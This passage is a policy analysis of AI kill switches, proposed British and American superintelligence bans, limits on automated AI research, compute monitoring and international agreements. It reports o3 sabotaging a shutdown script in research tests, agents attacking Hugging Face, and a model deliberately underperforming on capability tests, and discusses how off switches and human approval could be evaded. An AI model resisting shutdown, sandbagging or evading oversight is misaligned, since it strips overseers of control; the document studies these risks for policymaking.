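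The off switch must also be somewhere the model can't reach. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. Those models are now old, and sabotage was easy because the script was on a machine whose files the model could edit. A developer that cuts power to its servers from a separate system avoids that problem, as long as its AI agents don't also maintain that system.

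A government order would arrive too late to stop the fastest incidents, so the developer has to shut the model down itself, ideally through an automatic rule that doesn't wait for a manager. An order is much more useful when the danger lasts for days and the company disputes the danger or fears losing customers to a rival if it stops. In practice, a kill switch law would control companies more than machines, which is still valuable because a company's reluctance to stop is one of the likelier reasons for an emergency to get worse.

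As a last resort, British ministers can already make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough. These regulations have almost the force of an act of Parliament, and could order British organisations to disconnect an AI system or internet companies to block it. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid pandemic, preferring ordinary legislation. An AI emergency might leave no time to pass a new law, and unless officials had drafted the emergency regulations in advance, they would have to write them while it was happening.

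### What could go wrong with a power to stop

A stop order cannot recall model weights that are already public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. A government can reduce the use of a dangerous model by forbidding companies to host it, but it cannot find every downloaded copy. It can reliably stop such a model only before publication, and after that it has to rely on better defences. This is a serious limit, because Chinese companies publish the weights of some of the strongest models. The power is still useful for the most capable systems, whose weights developers mostly keep private.

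False alarms are expensive. Suppose a week's shutdown costs a developer $385 million in revenue, at $55 million a day, and costs its customers about ten times as much, for a total of roughly $4 billion. If the shutdown would prevent a disaster that does $100 billion of damage, officials should order it whenever they think the disaster's probability is above 4 per cent. If the probability were exactly 4 per cent each time, about 24 out of 25 orders would turn out to have been unnecessary. Few politicians could survive that record, even if their reasoning was sound, and after two or three false alarms officials would probably wait too long, as the Federal Aviation Administration did.

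Milder measures are the best answer to this. Moving customers back to the previous model for a week is far less disruptive than switching everything off, since the older version is often nearly as good. Officials are also more willing to take a step like this on weak evidence. The Kill Switch Act rightly provides for such measures, but the secretary can order them only after an incident, and they would be most useful when there was only a credible warning.

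The power is also open to abuse. Under the Kill Switch Act, the same cabinet member decides that an incident has occurred, gives the order and hears the first appeal, while the information that companies submit stays exempt from disclosure. An administration could shut down a company it disliked with little explanation. Congress could copy a protection from the Civil Contingencies Act, under which emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven. An AI order could likewise expire after a week unless a judge extended it. The judge would struggle with the technical evidence and might let a dangerous model return, but the company could appeal to someone outside the administration.

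Britain faces a particular difficulty because it hosts few of the developers it might need to stop. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain can still restrict the use of foreign products, however. Its aviation regulator barred the American-made Boeing 737 MAX from British airspace on 12 March 2019, a day before the US grounded it. Ministers could similarly tell hospitals and power companies to stop using a foreign model, and the October clause might let them investigate the model first.

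Unlike an aircraft kept out of British airspace, an AI agent running in an American data centre can do harm in Britain. It could attack a British hospital that has never used it, and ordering British customers to stop using it would not prevent the attack. The British government would have to ask the company or the American authorities to switch it off.

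## Prohibiting superintelligence until it can be controlled

The power to switch off an AI system helps only while people can still exercise it. A superintelligence, which would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, might be able to stop them from switching it off. Some politicians and scientists therefore want governments to ban building one until someone shows how to control it.

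### The argument and its critics

The best-known appeal for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025. More than 800 prominent people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former British defence secretary Des Browne. The statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of new AI data centres, quotes this wording.

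The case for a ban has four steps.

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI system that is more capable than its makers reliably do what they intend.
2. If such a system escaped control, people might never regain it, so developers could not learn from the failure and try again.
3. Developers are trying to build one, and might succeed before anyone works out how to control it.
4. A state can stop them, or at least slow them down, at a cost worth paying.

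Browne supports the first two steps with a comparison in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne writes that AI scientists cannot offer the same reassurance because they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. The physicists had a tested theory of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI models behave. Without one, nobody can show whether the danger is small or large. The comparison is mainly an argument that the builders should have to prove their system safe.

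Few people in this debate reject the first step outright, and AISI's directors told Burnham much the same thing. The dispute is over how researchers will find the answer. Anthropic argued in 2023 that much safety research needs the most capable models. If so, a ban could stop the research that would make the ban unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the second step because they expect society to recover from accidents. British ministers have treated the third step as an open question.

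President Trump rejects the fourth. In September he told an audience that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some people who accept the danger do not support a ban either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the American bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

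Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, is closer to the campaigners. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, reports Irving's view that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet, and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan". That view does not commit Irving to supporting Sobel's bill.

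### What ministers told the Lords

Peers pressed the government on superintelligence several times in January 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, who had secured the debate on loss of control, feared that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). On 26 January Lord Hunt urged ministers to start talks with other countries on safety controls. The minister replied that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it, and that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use (Westminster Brief). When a Liberal Democrat peer asked what had happened to Labour's promise of binding regulation, the minister declined to speculate about future legislation.

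Hunt opened a full debate three days later. Answering for the government, Baroness Lloyd said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, praised AISI's research, and argued that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February another minister, Lord Leong, told peers that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). If that date is a real possibility, waiting for better evidence could use up most of the time available to pass a law.

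Baroness Harding suggested a precedent for acting early. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. Her committee proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, though at the time they could not keep one alive for nearly that long. Parliament made the limit law in 1990. In 2016 a team in Cambridge kept embryos alive for 13 days and ended its experiment because of the limit. Parliament can evidently set a limit before scientists are able to reach it, but nobody has found a way to measure superintelligence that is as simple as counting days.

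### The British and American bills

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, wrote the draft of Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*). Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. He told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" (Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

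Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act two weeks later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The table compares the American bill with ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the full draft behind Sobel's bill.

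| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | An AI system able to do serious damage to British security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services | A system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| What else it forbids | Automating AI research; deliberately improving any of four dangerous skills | Systems with any of six "precursor" traits; for now, development of advanced AI |
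| Who enforces it | The home secretary | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Highest penalties | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; for a company, the "corporate death penalty" |
| When it ends | No end date | No end date for the ban; the pause ends once the department has staff and rules |

The four skills in the British draft are hacking, manipulating people into doing harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Cloud companies and other large suppliers of AI computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, if they know, for what purpose. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting the developer watch, which would make it harder for the developer to train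 the next model to pass the same test. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule.

A fine of 10 per cent of annual revenue could be about $40 billion for Google DeepMind if a court counted the whole group, because its parent company, Alphabet, has revenue of roughly $400 billion a year. A court that convicted a developer of building a superintelligence would also have to order the forfeiture of the model's weights and, normally, their destruction.

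The American bill's pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (The Next Web, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After the pause, developers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. Sanders and Casar present this as holding companies to their own promises, since Meta and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make their systems safe (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

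Neither bill is likely to become law soon. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government did not consider the bill the right approach and was exploring narrower measures against national security risks instead (Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The October amendment to the cyber bill is one of those measures. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, then sought a Commons debate to argue for restrictions on superintelligence (Mansfield (2026), *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons*).

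The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for Friday 13 November. A single MP can block it if the House does not have time to debate it that day, and backbenchers' bills very rarely pass without the government's support. The American bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but Trump could still veto it.

### Defining a system that does not exist

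A court could apply these definitions with confidence only after somebody had built the system, which would be too late if the argument for the ban is right. The American comparison with people also depends on which people and which tasks are chosen. Today's leading models would probably beat an average adult on most written tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they would not beat the best specialists in every field at all of their work. A regulator could compare models with experts on 100 tasks and ban any model that won more than half, but one or two tasks could then decide whether a model was legal, and a model that recognised the test might lose a few on purpose.

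Definitions based on the threat to the state avoid that comparison, but officials cannot safely run a direct test of whether a model could overthrow a government. These definitions may also cover too much. A prosecutor could argue that a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra can already damage British security by getting round the police or the intelligence services. Sobel's earlier kill switch amendment to the cyber bill has a similar problem. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "escape human oversight", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

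Supporters can reply that courts handle imprecise offences well enough when the offender's intention is clear. Some companies' names suggest that intention now, since Meta has a division called Superintelligence Labs and another company is called Safe Superintelligence. But a developer that feared prosecution could do the same work and describe it as building a better assistant.

The drafters' main answer is to regulate precursors, which inspectors can look for before a superintelligence exists. This is sensible, but both texts define the precursors too broadly. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the American bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and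 another concerns hacking. The sponsors say that today's models can do both, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. To make the text match his description, Congress would have to set a limit for each ability and specify what happens to existing models.

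The British draft would prohibit some useful work. Suppose a security firm in Leeds trains an agent to find weaknesses in its customers' networks, and the agent becomes much better at breaking in without human direction. Read literally, the draft would treat this as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a possible life sentence, and the firm could not defend itself by showing that it meant well. The draft also has no exemption for safety research. Because it binds the government as well as companies, AISI might break the law by letting agents plan and run alignment experiments on their own.

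### Limiting automated AI research

A narrower law might forbid only recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November, the day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI". He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" to do so might even attract Republicans. Such a ban would have a great advantage over a ban on superintelligence, because officials can observe the work while it is happening. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI a similar power, though its sponsors present it as regulation rather than prohibition.

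Casar has not explained how his shorter bill would define recursive self-improvement. When asked on the podcast how a ban would work, he pointed to the longer bill, but according to Reason, that bill uses the term only once and never defines it. ControlAI's more precise draft forbids AI research in which a system sets or materially influences the goals or methods, unless a person specified or approved them before each important stage.

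A researcher might leave an agent to design, run and improve training experiments overnight. If each stage took two hours and the agent started the next one itself, it would complete 12 a day, and the company would be breaking the law. The work would be legal if the agent had to wait for the researcher each morning, but it would then complete only one stage a day. The rule would therefore slow research to the speed at which people can review it, which is roughly what those who fear a runaway acceleration want.

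The company could get around this by paying someone to click "approve" all night. For the four dangerous skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such wording for automated research. Parliament could extend that wording to automated research. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the reviewers understood what they were approving, and approving everything out of tiredness is an example of passive loss of control.

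### Finding secret work

A ban could push research underground, one of the critics' objections listed in the online article *Superintelligence ban*. In some fields, secret research takes very little equipment. For example, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and the authorities learned of it only after the twins were born. Training a frontier model takes far more equipment, at least for now.

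An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, about 3,200 chips in 400 servers could carry out 10²⁵ operations, the American bill's threshold, in three months. But if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall to a sixty-fourth in four years. The same result would then take 50 chips in seven servers, which a company could keep in a back room.

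Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need. If it needed 10²⁸ operations, 1,000 times today's threshold, a developer would need 3.2 million of these chips for three months now, or 50,000 in four years' time. A site with 50,000 chips uses about 70 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from the electricity company, so monitoring large data centres could work for years. It would hardly work at all if a superintelligence needs no more computing power than today's models. A ban might also slow efficiency gains, many of which come from frontier developers.

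Chips used for forbidden research look much like chips used to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. ControlAI's draft would require suppliers to report suspicious use, but the suppliers' regular reports would list only customers who use more than a set share of a supplier's capacity. A customer using 3,200 of a supplier's million chips would be using 0.3 per cent of its capacity and might not be listed. A threshold based on the amount of computing power used would work better.

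Insiders are another source of information, because a project with thousands of chips needs many engineers and any of them might talk. The draft would offer immunity to people who report offences in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It would also require a scheme that encourages companies to report accidental breakthroughs without fear of being charged. But a project run by a small group of loyal staff, helped by capable AI agents, would be much harder to detect.

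### The benefits of going ahead

A controllable superintelligence could be extremely valuable. Suppose, generously, that it would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. Counting only the lives of people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the system killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. If the system would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be 0.07 points.

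Evan Hubinger estimates the danger at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Someone who agrees could easily think a year's delay worthwhile, provided that researchers used it to make progress. If developers took the same risk afterwards, the delay would gain very little. A longer ban would have to lower the risk more to be worthwhile. On the generous assumption, a ten-year ban would have to lower it by about 7 points, which is impossible if the risk was only 5 per cent to begin with.

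Supporters say that a ban need not sacrifice much because work on specialised systems could continue. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful to medical researchers and could not seize political power. The argument is good for tools of that kind but weaker for general-purpose agents, whose ability to do many kinds of scientific work also makes them resemble the system that campaigners fear.

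### How a ban would end

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional ban, but neither bill has a procedure for lifting the prohibition. A later Parliament or Congress would have to repeal it. The statement's conditions need more detail before a legislature could use them. Scientific consensus might mean a vote by an academy, a review by an expert panel or the absence of serious dissent, and public support might mean a poll or a referendum.

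Developers would also find it difficult to prove that they can control a system the law forbids them to build. They could start with weaker systems and show that their control methods keep working as capability increases. Mathematical results, such as those from AISI's research on debate, might support the claim that the methods would still work beyond the tested range. A regulator could then allow one limited step at a time and stop if the evidence worsened. People who think a much more capable system could defeat safeguards in new ways would not accept this evidence, so by their standard a conditional ban might be almost permanent.

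### Whether the work would move abroad

ControlAI's draft bill applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. It would most affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If the company moved its frontier research to California, Britain would lose jobs and expertise, and the world would be no safer. A minister who expects that can reasonably oppose the bill even if they accept everything its supporters say about the danger.

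An American ban would have a much larger effect because most of the leading developers are American. But it would give foreign rivals time to catch up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such an agreement.

The British campaigners likewise regard a national law as a first step. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for individual countries to act first and then build pressure for a treaty. Browne believes governments could agree on one because no state benefits when anyone builds a technology nobody can control. That is true if their leaders accept the first two steps of the argument, but a leader who expects to control a superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first. Sobel concedes that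 his bill alone may not produce an international agreement, but he thinks it would force the British government to confront the danger.

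## Why one country's rules reach only so far

British law can reach Google DeepMind's laboratories in London, but most other frontier developers are in the United States or China. People worldwide use these developers' models, and an escaped agent can attack a computer in a country that had no say in how the agent was built. Strict rules at home therefore give a state only part of the protection it wants, and its companies may fall behind foreign competitors.

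### What the US and Britain can each do alone

The United States has by far the most power over AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so Congress could impose audits, licences or shutdowns on most of the leading developers without other countries' agreement.

The United States also strongly influences who gets advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and American export rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called second-tier. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

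The US could offer China chips in return for safety commitments, but this would narrow its lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The offer may also be losing its appeal. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips.

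Britain cannot stop OpenAI from training a model in Texas, but it can set conditions for selling AI to 69 million people in one of the world's largest economies. The EU has tried this on a larger scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act, although Meta refused. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, and a company that would accept European rules might not accept British ones.

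Britain's more unusual assets are AISI and the country's ability to bring rivals together. American developers let AISI test their models although no law requires it, and both the US and China attended the Bletchley summit. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prime minister is pitching Britain as an honest broker. That role depends on other governments wanting a deal.

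### The case for staying ahead

The competition argument is that a rule slows down only the people who obey it. If American developers pause and Chinese developers don't, the Chinese developers will still build the powerful model, and it will belong to an authoritarian government. Once AI does most AI research, a country that is six months ahead might soon be years ahead, and its rival might never catch up. A treaty would make this worse if democracies kept to it while a closed state signed and cheated.

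The Trump administration also argues that capable models are a defence, and Bessent called the American lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the US opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had said in June that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

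This argument is strong if the main danger is what a hostile government would do with advanced AI, but much weaker against loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer does not serve the country where it was built. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Some precautions, such as reporting incidents or keeping a working off switch, also slow a developer very little, and protecting a model's weights from theft preserves the lead.

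### How far behind is China?

China is a long way behind the US in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026, Epoch put that at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China has plenty of electricity but is short of good chips. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, which is about 50% more than real H100s need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together would give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output. Chinese chips also run on buggy and poorly documented software, so Chinese developers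 will probably prefer to train on Western chips for some years, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

None of this prevents China from building a dangerous model. Horinger could carry out 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about five weeks if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. But China lacks the capacity to train many such models while also running huge numbers of AI researchers.

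The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and late in the year they were still some months behind. If seven months is about right, the US could take some precautions without losing its lead, but not others. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait before using each new model for research would delay superintelligence by about four months, which would leave three months of the lead. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too. An American slowdown might slow China a little, because Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, but nobody knows by how much.

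China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about politically sensitive content, and a model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they don't cover internal research, which is the work most likely to lead to a loss of control.

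### What the summits bound anyone to do

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023.

| Summit | What the main declaration supported | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Studying the risks of frontier AI together | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Cooperation on safety, and a voluntary code of conduct for developers | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
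| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits, through voluntary projects | Signed | Signed | Signed |

None of the declarations requires a government to pass a law or a company to delay a model. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. The promises companies made in Seoul were also voluntary.

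Britain and the US declined to sign the Paris text for different reasons. The British government said it was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, as Stan recalls. A year later the US signed in New Delhi, but a White House adviser there said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. A government can evidently sign such a declaration without changing its policy.

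The summits had more effect through what governments set up around them. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report and the launch of AISI. After Seoul, ten members, including Britain, the US, Japan and the EU, formed a network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members have run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. Britain became the network's coordinator in December 2025. The network helps its members compare results, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model, and China is not a member.

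### The Prime Minister's statement

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham asked other countries to commit to the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" that he wants them to agree on. The table pairs each with a rule that could put it into practice.

| Guardrail | A possible rule | What Britain requires now |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Tested monitoring and a working off switch | Nothing specific to frontier developers |
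| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A legal deadline for reports, as in California | No duty on developers to report rogue agents |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Guaranteed access for outside testers | Voluntary testing by AISI |
| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | Strong protection for model weights | General criminal and data protection law |

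The first guardrail contains two promises, one much harder to keep than the other. Nobody knows how to guarantee that AI will do what people want. It is more realistic to require that people can notice a fault and intervene, although AISI's own tests suggest that monitoring is getting harder. The last guardrail is more an aspiration than a rule.

Burnham's main warning was about AI systems that build better AI systems, but none of the guardrails would limit how much AI research a company may automate. A developer could report its progress honestly, let in independent experts and still go as fast as it liked. The guardrails include no steps to take if the experts conclude that the risks are out of control.

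Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20 suits the purpose better than a group of allies because both the US and China belong to it. It cannot compel its members, but Stan points out that national governments cite its agreed language when they act at home.

Politico, in an analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, compares Burnham's plan with a British precedent, Gordon Brown's work as chair of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. Brown had the advantage of acting after a disaster had already happened. In April 2009 his London summit created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system but cannot fine anyone. Most large countries then wrote tougher international standards on bank capital into their own rules, although no treaty required it. But in January 2025 the Bank of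 England delayed the last part of those standards until 2027 because it did not yet know what the US would do.

The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times. In the meantime, he has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

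At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It is meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI" as well as manage the risks. The committee has no new legal powers, but it could settle arguments between departments, which the government needs. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

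Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for one. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for comprehensive AI legislation in September. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing regulators.

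Waiting for other countries makes sense for a rule that would only drive research abroad, but less sense for incident reporting, which is little work for a developer and which California introduced without waiting for Congress. Britain would also find it easier to ask the rest of the G20 to pass reporting laws if it had one itself.

### The American, Chinese and company responses

The compact had no text in early December, so nobody could sign it. But the US, which holds the G20 presidency until Britain takes over, had already asked members in September not to create new bodies to govern AI. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). His administration is divided over AI strategy, however, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). The compact might still get American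 support if it created no new body.

China sounds more willing. At the Shenzhen meeting, 11 days before Burnham's statement, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)), which is almost exactly Burnham's principle. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. China gives up little by taking this position while the US refuses. In February 2026, the US was one of only two countries to vote against the UN General Assembly's appointment of a scientific panel on AI.

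The US and China have nevertheless agreed on some things directly. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention that agreement, and EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. An incident channel could still be very useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick, credible call could prevent retaliation.

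Burnham discussed the risks with Amodei and with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his statement, and planned to speak to Sam Altman afterwards. The three executives had already published their own plans. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all of them favour independent testing and a body led by the US, though they disagree about Washington's role. Such a body could be effective because most of the developers are American, but China would be unlikely to let it inspect Chinese laboratories.

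LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" for a human-centred approach to AI in early December. Talks had begun two months earlier, after King Charles invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland, so the principles were not a reply to Burnham. The principles are voluntary, and Anthropic's refusal that same week to give MPs the unredacted METR report is a better indication of how far companies will go without a law.

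### Checking that other countries comply

States have learned to be wary of agreements they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a large secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty banning US and Soviet medium-range missiles let the two countries station inspectors outside each other's factories. Frontier AI models would be harder to inspect this way, because they are files rather than large objects that have to leave through a factory gate.

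The computers that train AI are easier to find. Epoch made its estimate for Horinger without entering the site, using satellite images, the size of the cooling equipment, company statements and information about chips. These methods can show roughly how much computing power a large site has, but not what its owner does with it. Companies can also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US cannot know how China is using computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

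In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect a data centre without reading everything in it. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would later give inspectors a record of how it trained its models, and they would repeat small parts of the training to check that it produced those fingerprints. A hidden training run would leave fingerprints that matched nothing in the record.

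Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 5,000 of them, enough to carry out 10²⁵ operations in about two months. If inspectors checked 100 chips at random, the chance of missing all 5,000 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But if the 5,000 chips were in an undeclared building, inspecting the declared site would not find them. The scheme also needs chips that their owner cannot tamper with, and both governments would have to trust whoever made them.

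Training is only part of the problem, because much automated AI research consists of running existing models. To check whether people were still in charge, an inspector would have to read the AI agents' logs and interview staff. This would make companies fear losing their best ideas and governments fear that the inspectors were spies. Inspectors from a neutral country, or software that answers an agreed question without revealing the underlying data, could reduce those fears, but nobody has tried either on a frontier developer.

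How good the inspections need to be depends on how each government values the possible outcomes. Suppose a government scores them out of 10. It gives 8 to both countries holding back, 6 to racing alone, 3 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while its rival races. If it believes that its rival will comply with probability *p*, holding back is worth 8*p* and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 60 per cent, so inspections only need to make the government more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will comply. But if the government scores racing alone at 9, it will race even if it is certain that its rival will comply. Inspections cannot change that decision unless the government is first convinced that winning the race is more dangerous than it thinks.
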